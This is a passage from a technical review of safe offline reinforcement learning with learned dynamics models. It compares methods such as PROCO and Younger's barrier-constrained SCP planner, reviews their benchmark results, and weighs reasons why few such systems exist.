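Let δ be the largest error of one simulated step, measured as the distance between the predicted and true distributions over next states. After t steps, the two distributions can differ by up to tδ. If an infeasible state leads to a certain violation after t steps, and h is −1 in safe states and 25 in violations as in FISOR, the weaker result becomes

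Q_h(s, a) ≥ −(1 − γᵗ) + 25γᵗ − γᵗtKδ.

K is the most that the expected value of h can change per unit of distance between distributions. Since h ranges from −1 to 25, K = 26 is always large enough if the distance is total variation, and the bound simplifies to

Q_h(s, a) ≥ 26γᵗ(1 − tδ) − 1.

PROCO is certain to detect the danger only if the right-hand side is positive. The car that brakes too late runs off the end of the road after 20 steps, so with γ = 0.99, the one-step error δ must be below about 0.048. If a strict cost function counts the last 20 metres of road as unsafe, the car enters the unsafe stretch on the sixth step, and δ can be as high as 0.16.

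The exact numbers are unreliable because Xue and colleagues define δ as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the step from δ to tδ requires total variation, which can be much larger than the divergence when both are small. The direction of the effect is still clear, since a nearer violation takes fewer simulated steps to reach and errors compound over fewer steps.

A wide margin also helps with physical obstacles, because the dynamics model was trained on data without collisions and will probably predict them badly. In Push2, the strict function classifies the robot as unsafe within 0.6 metres of a pillar, so the model only has to predict the robot's approach.

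The margin also rules out safe behaviour. A car moving at 5 metres per second can stop within 2.5 metres, but the strict function classifies it as unsafe anywhere in the last 20 metres.

### Results on 17 safe-only tasks

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 12 navigation tasks and 5 velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They took the usual logs, which contain many violations, and removed all but 100 of the unsafe samples for each task, keeping those only to check the cost function. They combined PROCO with three model-free methods. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. A normalised cost of 1 corresponds to 10 units of cost per episode.

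| Method | Reward: alone / with PROCO | Normalised cost: alone / with PROCO | Safe tasks of 17: alone / with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 0.14 | 10.70 / 0.60 | 0 / 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 0.11 | 4.96 / 0.69 | 1 / 12 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 0.19 | 6.99 / 1.44 | 2 / 8 |

Xue and colleagues describe these changes as safety improvements of 1,011%, 427% and 555%. Those percentages are the drops in normalised cost multiplied by 100, so a drop of 10.1 becomes about 1,010%. Measured in the usual way, cost fell by 94%, 86% and 79%.

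Without PROCO, even plain behaviour cloning was unsafe, with a normalised cost of 4.44, although no state in its training data violated the constraint. This is probably partly because Xue and colleagues deliberately kept states of varying feasibility when they built the datasets. The logs can therefore include a robot heading for a hazard but not reaching it, and a policy that imitates this movement will reach the hazard.

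This construction suits PROCO because it leaves many logged states close enough to hazards that a single simulated step can cause a violation. Logs from operators who always kept their distance would contain fewer such states, and a dynamics model trained on those logs would predict the robot's motion near hazards less accurately.

The drop in reward is large. FISOR with PROCO is safe on 15 tasks, but on five of them its normalised reward is 0.03 or lower, so the robot achieves almost nothing. The result is better on PointGoal1, where cost fell from 5.70 to 0.96 and the policy kept about half of its reward (0.35 instead of 0.73).

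The policies also do not satisfy the hard constraint. An average normalised cost of 0.60 means 6 units of cost per episode. On four of the tasks that count as safe, including PointGoal1, the spread across runs implies that at least one of the three runs exceeded even the limit of 10 units.

According to one of the paper's theorems, adding PROCO cannot make a method less safe by causing it to underestimate danger, however inaccurate the dynamics model is. For every logged state, V_h with PROCO is either positive or at least as high as it was without PROCO. In logs without violations, however, V_h without PROCO is −1 everywhere, its lowest possible value, so the theorem holds trivially. The theorem also covers only the critic's values, not the cost that the policy incurs. In the experiments, cost rose with PROCO in 3 of the 51 combinations of task and method, including from 0.00 to 2.08 for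 LSPC on the two-legged walking robot.

Xue and colleagues also compared PROCO's feasibility critic with one trained with FISOR on data with many violations. Their labels mostly matched, and PROCO's critic almost never labelled a state safe that the other labelled unsafe. This is encouraging, but the reference critic is only an estimate. Keswani and colleagues, who build their hazard critic in the same way, found that it misses some danger even when the data contain many violations.

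PROCO's simulated data helped methods with a soft constraint much less. CPQ's average cost fell from 17.58 to 4.33, BCQ-Lag's from 8.66 to 3.08, and COptiDICE's from 3.37 to 2.95. None of the three was safe on more than 4 of the 17 tasks.

### Which parts matter

Xue and colleagues removed or changed one component of PROCO at a time, using FISOR as the underlying method.

| Version | Reward | Normalised cost |
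|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| No dynamics model, only relabelled logs | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Dynamics model, but no relabelling of the logs | 0.17 | 1.01 |
| All simulated data used for every critic and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| No noise added to simulated actions | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| No instruction to make the cost function strict | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| No checks on the cost function | 0.15 | 1.45 |

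FISOR alone has a cost of 10.70. Relabelling the logs with the strict cost function lowers this to 1.27 without any simulation. The dynamics model then roughly halves the remaining cost and raises the number of safe tasks from 7 to 15. The model matters because it takes the average cost below the limit, but most of the reduction comes from the written knowledge of what is dangerous.

When PROCO trained the reward critic and the policy on simulated steps as well, the cost hardly changed but the reward fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Xue and colleagues attribute this drop to model errors that destabilise the value estimates. The result supports using only logged steps for reward.

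Without the checks on the cost function, the average cost more than doubled. This test removed both the check on the unsafe samples and the target for the safe ones, so it does not show how PROCO would perform with the target alone. Owners whose logs contain no violations would have only the target, but every main result relies on the 100 unsafe samples.

Varying the rollout length gives the clearest evidence about the dynamics model. The averages below are computed from the paper's results for each task.

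| Rollout length | Normalised cost, 12 navigation tasks | Normalised cost, 5 velocity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| 1 step | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 2 steps | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 steps | 6.18 | 0.18 |

On the velocity tasks, where the model is fairly accurate, rollout length makes little difference. On the navigation tasks, five-step rollouts are far worse than no simulation. Five steps is short for ordinary offline learning, where MC-ETM uses the same length. Xue and colleagues attribute the failure to model errors and suggest using a more powerful model, such as a diffusion model.

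A single simulated step can still affect the values of states further from the hazard, because once the critic learns that a state is infeasible, its updates pass that value back along the logged trajectory. The model therefore doesn't need a long rollout. It only has to predict the last step into danger, which the logs lack.

The choice of language model had a smaller effect. Of the three models tested, all from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, used in the main experiments, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave average costs of 0.60 and 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97. Repeated feedback mattered more, as the cost fell from 1.45 with no revisions to 0.90 with up to five and 0.60 with up to ten. PROCO's extra computation was modest, adding at most about 0.8 hours on a single graphics card to the 1.9 hours that the policy needed for a CarButton task.

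### When the logs do contain accidents

Xue and colleagues then returned some of the unsafe data to the logs. When they returned 10% of it, FISOR alone was still far from safe, with an average normalised cost of about 7 for each of three random selections. With PROCO, the cost was about 0.75. As the share of unsafe data increased, PROCO's reward stayed about the same and its cost rose moderately, probably because the policy also imitates logged actions, more of which were now unsafe.

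Using PROCO involved a trade-off only when all the unsafe data was available. In that case, PROCO still made the policy safer, but FISOR earned more reward without it. Owners with thousands of recorded crashes may therefore prefer to leave PROCO out, unless they want a larger safety margin than FISOR alone provides.

Comparing results across papers gives a rough idea of how much recorded violations help. Zheng and colleagues trained FISOR on the full data and report an average reward of 0.30 and a cost of 0.35 on the nine tasks that both papers cover. FISOR with PROCO, trained on the safe-only data, averages 0.15 and 0.36 on the same tasks. The training settings differ, and the papers may scale rewards differently, but FISOR with PROCO seems to be about as safe without the recorded violations, while earning about half the reward.

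## Planning in a world model with safety as an explicit constraint

A planner generates rollouts while the robot is running, whereas DeepThermal, FOSP and PROCO generate them only while training a policy. At each step, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that does well in the model, carries out the first action, and searches again from the next real state. Users can therefore change a constraint without retraining, much as TREBI's users can change the budget. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) applies this approach to safe offline learning. MBOP, an older offline planner, had already shown that users could add constraints at run time.

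### MBOP: a constraint added after training

*Model-Based Offline Planning* (MBOP; Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) trains three small ensembles on the logs. One predicts the next state and reward, one imitates the logged actions, and one predicts the return over a fixed number of further steps. At each step, MBOP generates at least 100 rollouts by adding random noise to the imitated actions. The plan is the average of the sampled action sequences, each weighted by exp(w₁R), where R is the rollout's predicted return.

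To add a constraint, the user writes a function that gives undesirable states a negative score. The sum S of these scores over a rollout changes its weight to

exp(w₁R + w₂S).

In one test, a cart balancing a pole had to stay on one half of its track. It stayed there and scored above 750 points, compared with up to about 845 without the constraint. A walking robot that had to keep its torso below a certain height did so about 80% of the time.

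The weight w₂ sets how much safety counts relative to reward, so a high enough reward can outweigh a safety penalty. If both weights are 1, a rollout with R = 10 and S = −3 counts 7.4 times as much as a safe one with R = 5. Averaging can also turn safe plans into an unsafe one, if some pass a hazard on the left and others on the right. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) argues that MBOP depends heavily on its imitation networks and that they restrict the search too much.

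### Samplers score or reject plans

Two common sampling planners are model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which MBOP extends, and the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM repeatedly samples action sequences around the best ones so far. CAP and SafeDreamer use versions of CEM that reject sequences whose predicted cost is over the limit.

Rejecting unsafe action sequences avoids having to choose a penalty for safety violations, but the planner has to find a safe sequence by chance. If a random action is safe with probability 0.7 at each step, about 14 of 512 random sequences will be safe for 10 steps, but probably none will be safe for 30.

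*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compares penalizing constraint violations with rejecting plans that violate constraints. In the test task, a robot could reach its goal only by leaving a lane or crossing a forbidden region. A planner that penalized both violations equally reached the goal in all 40 runs but broke the more important constraint in 31. A planner that put satisfying both constraints first broke neither but never reached the goal. The paper's own planner filters plans by one requirement at a time, in order of priority. With progress toward the goal ranked first, it always reached the goal and broke only the less important constraint.

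Searching for longer can make plans worse. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed CEM's plan after each round of a search on a task with a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model predicted that the plans ended ever closer to the goal. This is model exploitation. Scores based on the model's predictions barely distinguished the failed plans from the successful ones.

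### A barrier at every step

Younger makes safety a constraint of the optimisation problem, so the constraint's gradient shows the planner how to change an unsafe plan. The constraint uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones (the opposite of FISOR's h). Each step of the plan must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now).

Zeng, Li and Sreenath (2021) explain in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that h can then shrink by at most a fraction α per step. If α is between 0 and 1 and h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

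In Younger's planner, h is the predicted distance to the nearest violation minus a margin ε, and α is 0.05. If the wheeled robot is 0.6 metres from a hazard and ε is 0.2 metres, h is 0.4. After the next step, h must be at least 0.38, so the robot can move at most 2 centimetres closer. If the robot is already 10 centimetres inside the margin, h is −0.1 and must rise to at least −0.095, so the robot has to start moving out of the margin.

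The condition can reveal that the robot is approaching too fast, whereas distance alone does not show whether a state is feasible. The condition allows the car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the end of the road, to cover at most 1.5 metres in the next tenth of a second. Even with full braking the car covers almost 2 metres, so no action satisfies the condition. With α = 0.1, the limit would be 3 metres, and the braking car would satisfy the condition for eight steps before breaking it on the ninth. Planning ten steps ahead would reveal this conflict in advance, but checking only the next step would not.

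A barrier also gives an optimiser more guidance than a classifier that labels states safe or unsafe. Ravula and Ramesh (2026) point out in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* that a classifier's gradient is almost zero far from an obstacle and rises abruptly close to it. On a simulated robot arm with one fixed obstacle, planning with their barrier succeeded in 75.6% of trials, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 classifier settings. With randomly placed obstacles, the success rate fell to 33%.

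### Networks smooth enough to linearise

Younger's world model compresses 53 sensor readings into a code of 32 numbers. Four networks use this code to predict the next code, the reward, the value of the state at the end of the plan, and the distance to the nearest violation. The value network learns by expectile regression on only logged actions. The distance network learns from distances that Younger calculates from the robot's lidar, which measures how close objects are.

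The planner replaces each network with a linear approximation around the current plan. This approximation is accurate only if the network's slope changes slowly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that training a model to predict the next state gives no reason to expect well-behaved gradients. Younger therefore limits how strongly each layer can amplify changes, so that a network's output changes by at most c times as much as its input. The networks' activation function also replaces |t|, whose slope jumps at zero, with the smooth function √(t² + δ²).

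Together these limits bound the error of the linear approximation by (β/2)‖Δ‖², where Δ is the change in the input and β limits how fast the slope can change. For c = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, β is at most 104, so the error is at most 0.52 for a change of size 0.1 and at most 0.0052 for a change of size 0.01.

Smooth networks can still be wrong, and the planner has no ensemble or penalty for uncertainty. Its value network avoids unseen actions during training, but the planner may still apply that network to codes far from any in the logs.

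### Linearise, solve, re-roll

The optimisation method is successive convex programming (SCP). It repeats the following steps:

1. Linearise the dynamics, reward, value and barrier condition around the current plan.
2. Solve the resulting problem for a better plan, with a penalty for moving far from the current one.
3. Run the new actions through the full world model.
4. Compare the actual improvement in the model with the improvement that the linear approximation predicted. If the ratio is at least 0.25, accept the plan. Otherwise reject it and increase the penalty, which makes the next change smaller.
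5. Stop when the plan barely changes, or after 40 rounds.

As *Successive Convexification of Non-Convex Optimal Control Problems and Its Convergence Properties* (2016) explains, linearising a problem can leave it with no solution even when the original has one. SCP therefore permits constraint violations, called slack, but penalises them heavily. In Younger's planner, violating the barrier condition by 1 centimetre at one step incurs a penalty of 1, as large as the bonus for reaching a goal. If the penalty is high enough, the best plan uses no slack whenever a safe plan exists nearby.

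SCP improves a plan only by small changes, so if the first plan passes a hazard on the dangerous side, SCP will probably not find the route on the other side. Younger therefore runs a small MPPI search first, with six rounds of 512 sequences. SCP then starts from the MPPI plan or the previous step's plan, whichever scores better.

### What a certified plan proves

Younger calls a plan certified if SCP has converged and the plan satisfies the barrier condition at every step in the model. Such a plan is approximately a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, meaning it is feasible and, to first order, no small change would improve it, though a very different plan could still be better.

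Certification does not check whether the model is accurate. On PointGoal1 with no margin, the planner certified 97% of its steps, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. With a margin of 0.5 metres, it certified only 58% of steps, and violations fell to 7%. The wider margin left room for errors in the model but made plans harder to certify.

If sequential convex programming (SCP) converges with nonzero slack, there is probably no feasible plan close to the current one. But if a sampler finds no safe action sequence, either none exists or it drew too few samples, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

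### Results on two navigation tasks

Younger used the DSRL logs for PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, which contain 2,022 and 3,442 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. Younger cut each trajectory at its first violation, which left about 0.88 million and 1.15 million steps. Test episodes also ended at the first violation, a much stricter rule than DSRL's usual cost limits.

The main comparison covers 240 episodes per planner, with margins from 0.1 to 0.5 metres. MPPI and CEM drew 65,536 sequences per round so that they took about as long as SCP with its sampled start. With that start, 21% of SCP's episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for both MPPI and CEM. Without it, 58% of SCP's episodes did.

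The difference between 21% and 25% could be due to chance, and it appears only for models with c = 1.5. The table gives SCP's violation rate minus each sampler's, in percentage points. Every 95% interval includes zero.

| World models | Against MPPI | Against CEM |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1.5 (main comparison) | −3.8 | −3.3 |
| c = 1.2 | +1.7 | +3.8 |
| No limit on c | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| All six models | −0.1 | +0.7 |

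The extra samples did not make the samplers safer either. On PointGoal1 with c = 1.5, CEM's violation rate was 18% with 512 sequences per round and 26% with 65,536. The smaller search took 0.03 seconds per step, while SCP took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that needs ten commands per second.

SCP achieved clearly higher returns than the equally slow samplers when plans were 20 or 30 steps long, but each step then took 2.2 to 3.6 seconds. At 20 steps, samplers with only 512 sequences achieved about the same return as SCP in far less time. Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, so differences between the models may also explain why results changed with plan length.

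Younger also checked whether SCP exploits the model more than sampling does. At horizon 10, all the planners overestimated their future return by about 2, which is more than their average episode return, but SCP's error was no larger than the sampling planners'.

SCP was not compared with a learned offline policy. On PointGoal1, it earned an average return of only 1.3, although about 80% of its episodes finished without a violation. FOSP's offline policy, which used camera images, earned 18.7 on the same task. FOSP had different training data and its episodes continued after violations, but such a large gap suggests that SCP's planner reached few goals.

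The evidence is also limited to one trained model per setting and 30 episodes for each combination of planner, model and margin. The two-dimensional actions favour samplers because they leave less to search, so SCP might do better on robots with more controls. It would still need distance measurements, which a robot with only a camera does not provide.

### Flagged plans and the missing fallback

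The learned barrier was more useful as a warning than as a constraint. With margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came within one planning horizon of a plan that broke the barrier condition in the model. A violation followed about 3% of the plans that broke the condition and about 0.04% of those that met it. The warnings worked equally well for MPPI and CEM, so they come from the barrier, not SCP.

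Younger's planner has no fallback, so when it finds no safe plan, it carries out one flagged as unsafe. This happens more often in crowded arenas. On PointGoal2, increasing the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 metres raised the violation rate from 13% to 43%, because the robot often had no feasible plan nearby. Across all six models, only 12 of 720 SCP episodes ended in a violation without a warning. A fallback controller that prevented every violation that came with a warning would therefore reduce the violation rate to about 2%.

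*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how to learn such a controller from a fixed dataset with labelled failures. Inside a world model, the method trains a safety value, similar to FISOR's, and a fallback policy that acts as safely as possible. At run time, the fallback policy takes over whenever the value indicates danger. *AnySafe* (2025) extends this kind of filter so that a user can provide an image at run time to specify what to avoid.

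A fallback might not prevent every flagged violation, because the state may already be infeasible when the warning comes. About 97% of flagged plans were not followed by a violation within the planning horizon, so a fallback that stopped the robot at every warning would often stop it unnecessarily. A fallback policy trained in the same world model as the planner could also fail where the planner does, because both would rely on the same wrong predictions.

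## What the cases share, and why there are so few

DeepThermal, FOSP, PROCO and Younger's planner all learn from fixed logs to predict the next state, and all optimize a reward under an explicit safety constraint. The table compares their designs and tests.

| | DeepThermal | FOSP | PROCO | Younger's planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Next sensor readings, reward, cost | Next latent code, image, reward, cost | Next state (a written program supplies the cost) | Next latent code, reward, later return, distance to a violation |
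| Where pessimism enters | Lower reward for unfamiliar steps; no unstable predictions | Cost critic that leans towards dangerous actions; imitation of logged actions | Most dangerous of five predictions; strict cost program | Safety margin around hazards; values fitted to logged actions |
| Do simulated data train the reward critic? | Yes, mixed with logged data | Yes, mixed with logged data | No | In part: predicted codes, but logged actions and rewards |
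| Constraint | Soft, on a weighted sum of costs | Soft, weighted by the chance of a violation | Hard | Hard, at every planned step |
| Baselines for safety | None | Two world-model methods | Model-free safe methods, alone and with PROCO | Two sampling planners; the same planner without a sampled start |
| Real-world test | Four power plants, with operators in control | Robot arm | None | None |

### Short rollouts and few direct comparisons

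All four systems use short or filtered rollouts. In the main tests, the length ranges from one step in PROCO to 15 in FOSP.

The systems also tie their reward estimates to recorded data. PROCO does this most strictly, since its reward critic never uses a simulated step. Younger's value network trains on codes that the model predicts several steps ahead, but the actions and rewards at those steps come from the logs. This exposes the network to slightly wrong codes without training it on actions that nobody took.

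The methods protect less consistently against errors in predicted cost. Only PROCO raises the predicted danger when its networks disagree, and Younger's margin is the same width wherever the robot is. None of the four uses the penalty the theory suggests, which adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost.

None of the four methods has been shown to beat a model-free safe method on ordinary logs, because three of them were never compared with one in their original papers. PROCO comes closest. On Xue and colleagues' logs without violations, FISOR with PROCO met the cost limit on 15 of 17 tasks, while CCAC met it on 3 and CDT on 1. But PROCO is an add-on to FISOR, and it used a written description of the danger and 100 unsafe samples that the other methods didn't have. Model-free methods are also weakest on logs without violations. When the logs contained all the recorded violations,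 FISOR earned more reward without PROCO than with it.

### How many there are

These four methods are the only clear cases found that include experiments. Wu and colleagues' pessimistic dual value iteration, which Chen and colleagues class as model-based, is a fifth if theoretical algorithms count.

Several other systems have most of the required properties. MBOP accepts a constraint at run time but treats it as a weighted penalty. VLM-SAFE trains in a world model but has no cost limit. The two latent safety filters, including AnySafe, learn to avoid failures and leave the task to another controller. Ravula and Ramesh plan a robot arm's motion in a latent space with a barrier constraint, so their planner may also count. TREBI, SDGD and OASIS generate whole trajectories and count only under the broader definition of a model. With all of these included, the total is about a dozen.

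There are more model-free methods than model-based ones. Chemingui and colleagues list 12 earlier safe offline methods and describe none of them as learning a dynamics model, although the list includes TREBI and OASIS. Later methods such as LSPC, FOCAL and O3SRL, and several theoretical algorithms, bring the number of model-free methods to at least 20.

There are at least four such methods, and there may be more, because the count comes from keyword searches, mostly of preprints, and from reference lists, which is much less thorough than a systematic review. One search by topic found only one of the four, PROCO. Searches for related terms, such as "safe model-based reinforcement learning" and "control barrier function", mostly return methods that collect new data while they learn. None of these searches would find unpublished industrial systems.

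### Safety filters and models from control engineering

Control engineers work on a similar problem in different terms. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) explains that control theory usually starts from a known dynamics model, whereas reinforcement learning starts from data. Methods that combine the two split the dynamics into a known part, derived from physics, and an unknown part, learned from data. For the wheeled robot, the known part could be how the wheels turn and the unknown part how much they slip.

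Many of these methods use a safety filter, which takes an action proposed by another controller and changes it as little as possible to make it safe. One example is RL-CBF, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) describe in their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It learns the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance as well as a value. The filter then solves

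minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to h(f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)) ≥ (1 − α)h(s),

where a₀ is the proposed action, f and g are the known dynamics, d is the learned part and h is the barrier function. This is the same barrier condition as in Younger's planner.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a hazard, one step lasts 0.1 seconds and α is 0.1. After the next step it must still be at least 0.45 metres away, so its speed towards the hazard can be at most 0.5 metres per second. If it might slip by up to 2 centimetres, the limit falls to 0.3 metres per second. The filter would then reduce a proposed speed of 0.8 metres per second to 0.3. Here uncertainty makes the constraint stricter, as it does with a cost penalty.

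According to Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if the known part is correct and the Gaussian process gives reliable confidence intervals. They consider these conditions a serious restriction for complex systems with many dimensions. RL-CBF updates its Gaussian process with new data during training, so it is not an offline method.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address two weaknesses of such filters in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*. Gaussian processes become slow on large datasets, and faster approximations tend to underestimate uncertainty. They use a faster approximation but set the safety margin by conformal prediction, which bases it on the size of past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the filter subtracts the 95th smallest error from each predicted barrier value.

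Conformal prediction assumes that future errors resemble past ones, which stops being true when the policy changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust the margin as the robot runs, widening it when errors are larger than expected. An offline learner cannot make this correction for a new policy, because a fixed dataset shows only the errors on logged behaviour. Even with a valid margin, if each step has an independent 5% chance of failure, a 200-step drive will almost certainly include a failure.

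Another approach, tube-based model predictive control, plans with tightened constraints while a second controller keeps the real system close to the plan. Brunke and colleagues explain that this guarantees safety if the set of possible disturbances is known. Younger's margin similarly tightens the constraint, but his planner has no known bound on the model's error and no second controller.

Some filters do learn from a fixed dataset. Ravula and Ramesh cite V-OCBF (2025), which uses such data to learn a barrier function with guidance from a value function. These filters closely resemble the four systems, but they do not themselves maximise reward. Younger notes that learned barriers mostly correct an existing controller's actions.

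### Each pair of properties is common

Safe offline learning is an active field, as the list of 12 methods shows. Model-based offline learning without a safety limit is also well established, with MOPO, MOReL, COMBO, MOBILE and many successors. Safe model-based methods are common in online learning.

This group includes CAP, SafeDreamer, and As and colleagues' LAMBDA. According to *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), LAMBDA learns a Bayesian world model and samples several plausible versions of the dynamics from it. It then trains the policy on an optimistic estimate of reward and a pessimistic estimate of cost.

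DRPO predicts a distribution for the worst future violation instead of a single value. It requires a chosen quantile of this distribution to fall within the safe range, so an action can fail the test even if its average outcome is safe. When the main policy's action fails during training, a second policy whose only objective is safety takes over.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, combine a planner with a safe policy in a system called SPOWL. At each step, SPOWL works as follows:

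1. The policy proposes several action sequences, and the world model predicts their reward and cost.
2. The planner searches for sequences with at least the average reward and at most the average cost of the policy's own proposals.
3. The critics compare the planner's first action with the policy's. SPOWL executes the planned action only if its estimated reward is at least as high and its estimated cost no higher.

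The last step limits the damage from a bad plan, as long as the critics' estimates are accurate. Latyshev and colleagues also describe MBPPOL, which trains a policy on simulated data from an ensemble, and MBRCE, which combines an ensemble with a planner and a separate cost predictor.

These methods show that a learned model and a cost limit can work together. They also suggest a reason the combination is rarer offline. Online, a model reduces the number of real trials, and so the number of accidents during training. Zanger and colleagues report that their model-based method needed far fewer training samples and incurred much less total cost than several model-free baselines. An offline learner causes no accidents during training, so a model can't provide this benefit.

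That explanation is conjecture, and it cannot be complete. Ordinary offline learning also gains nothing from saving real trials, yet researchers have built many model-based methods for it. Models are attractive there because they can generate experience that is missing from the logs, which should matter at least as much for safety.

### Cost errors and too much caution

No study seems to have asked researchers why they chose model-free methods. The evidence can show that a difficulty exists, but we can only infer that it explains why there are so few model-based systems.

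One proposed reason is that errors in predicted cost do more harm than errors in predicted reward. Yu, Zou and colleagues argue that mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one can be catastrophic, and the cost simulation lemma shows how small model errors can use up a cost limit. PROCO's experiments support this, since five-step rollouts made its policies much less safe on navigation tasks than no rollouts.

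The difficulty has therefore been demonstrated, at least for PROCO, but the claim that it explains the small number of systems has only been argued. It is not a sufficient explanation by itself, because model-free cost critics also make dangerous errors, and researchers have built many model-based safe methods for online learning despite the same problem. The explanation is stronger when combined with the lack of new data in offline learning, since an online robot can discover that a supposedly safe state is unsafe and retrain its model.

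A related argument is that combining several forms of pessimism leaves too little reward. A system might penalise uncertain rewards, raise cost estimates where they are uncertain, and keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. If each precaution independently ruled out 30% of the useful behaviour, only 34% would remain. In practice the loss should be smaller, because all three apply mainly to unfamiliar actions and so overlap.

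PROCO's policies earned little, but most of the drop in reward came from relabelling the logs with the strict cost program, not from the dynamics model. Some of FISOR's original reward came from unsafe behaviour that no safe policy could copy. CPQ, which uses no model, also earned almost nothing on many tasks. Heavy pessimism can remove most of the reward, but it is conjecture that this has discouraged work on models in particular.

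Pessimism is also less of a problem online. Yu, Zou and colleagues expect their safety estimate not to be overly conservative because the model becomes more accurate during training. With a fixed dataset, the model stays uncertain about regions the data do not cover, so the penalty there remains.

### Settings that need real trials

Model-based methods have several settings that affect safety, including the rollout length, the weight of the uncertainty penalty and the safety margin. A robot's owners cannot compare policies trained with different settings without letting an untested one control the robot.

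Younger's results show how much a setting can matter. A margin of 0.5 metres was the safest of those tested on PointGoal1, but on PointGoal2 it led to more violations than no margin, and to a negative average return. On PointGoal1, the average return was 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres and 0.6 with a margin of 0.5 metres. The owners cannot read the right margin for their arena directly from the logs.

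PROCO has a less obvious setting of this kind, the number of times it repeats its simulated rollouts. Xue and colleagues found that more repetitions lowered both cost and reward. Deciding when the policy is safe enough still requires knowing its real cost.

The obvious substitute is to estimate each policy's cost from the logs, but such estimates are unstable, and choosing among many settings makes their errors more harmful. Suppose ten settings all produce policies with a true cost of 12, the limit is 10, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. There is an 82% chance that at least one policy will appear to meet the limit, so if the owners choose the policy with the lowest estimated cost, they will probably deploy one that exceeds the limit.

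Evaluating the policies with the dynamics model would not solve the problem, because the same wrong predictions could produce both a policy and its good score. Held-out logs help to check the model's one-step predictions, but only for behaviour that the logs contain.

DeepThermal and PROCO adapt some thresholds to the logs, but someone still has to choose the percentile or the range that defines them.

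The tuning problem is well demonstrated, but model-free methods have it too. FISOR has settings for how strongly it favours safe actions and how far it departs from the logs, and CPQ depends on its threshold for unfamiliar actions. A model adds more settings, so tuning is a plausible but unproven reason to avoid model-based methods.

### Strong alternatives and standard code

In-sample methods are simpler than model-based ones, and two that use in-sample critics, FISOR and FOCAL, met the cost limit on every task in Keswani and colleagues' comparison. A new model-based method could hardly improve on that measure of safety, but it could still earn more reward or reduce the remaining violations.

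The strong benchmark results of model-free methods such as FISOR only partly explain why there are so few model-based safe methods. DeepThermal and CPQ both date from 2021, three years before FISOR, and few model-based safe methods appeared in between. In ordinary offline learning, model-based work has continued despite strong model-free competition. Researchers can also combine in-sample learning with a model, as FOSP, PROCO and Younger's planner do by using the same kind of regression as FISOR.

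Standard software may have reinforced the imbalance, since the 2023 OSRL library contains no model-based method. A researcher who starts from OSRL can easily compare a new method with several model-free baselines, but has to find or rebuild a model-based one.

The absence of such a baseline is documented, but its influence on researchers is conjecture. The library also came too late to explain the scarcity of methods in earlier years. The datasets themselves are not an obstacle, since Xue and colleagues and Younger both trained their models on them. The missing baselines probably explain the lack of direct comparisons better than they explain the lack of systems.

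### Work under other labels

Some of the apparent scarcity comes from how researchers classify their work. DeepThermal was presented as a system for improving combustion, FOSP as a method for fine-tuning, and Younger's planner as an application of trajectory optimisation, so a reader who finds one won't necessarily find the others.

The reference lists confirm that the systems are poorly connected. Xue and colleagues cite 63 works, but not DeepThermal or FOSP. Younger cites none of the other three systems. Chemingui and colleagues mention a 2022 work by Zhan and colleagues, probably DeepThermal, among the successes of offline learning in general, but do not list it among safe methods.

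Such omissions are easy in a field this large. In 2021, Brunke and colleagues estimated that publications on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens to more than a thousand within a few years. They wrote their review partly to give control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers a common vocabulary.

Different labels make the field look smaller than it is. This explanation has the most direct evidence of those proposed, because counting the systems under other labels raises the total from four to about a dozen. However, most of the added systems lack a reward objective, a cost limit or a next-state model, so the full combination remains uncommon even after a wider search.

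### Where a model could be worth the trouble

The case for models is strongest where model-free methods lack something they need. Learning from camera images may be one such setting, but FOSP has not been tested against a model-free safe method, so the advantage of simulated rollouts there is unproven.

Another argument for planners is that they can adapt when safety requirements change. Model-free methods such as CDT, CAPS and CCAC can also do this when only the size of the limit changes. The sequence model in *SaFormer* (2023) can too, within the range the data cover.

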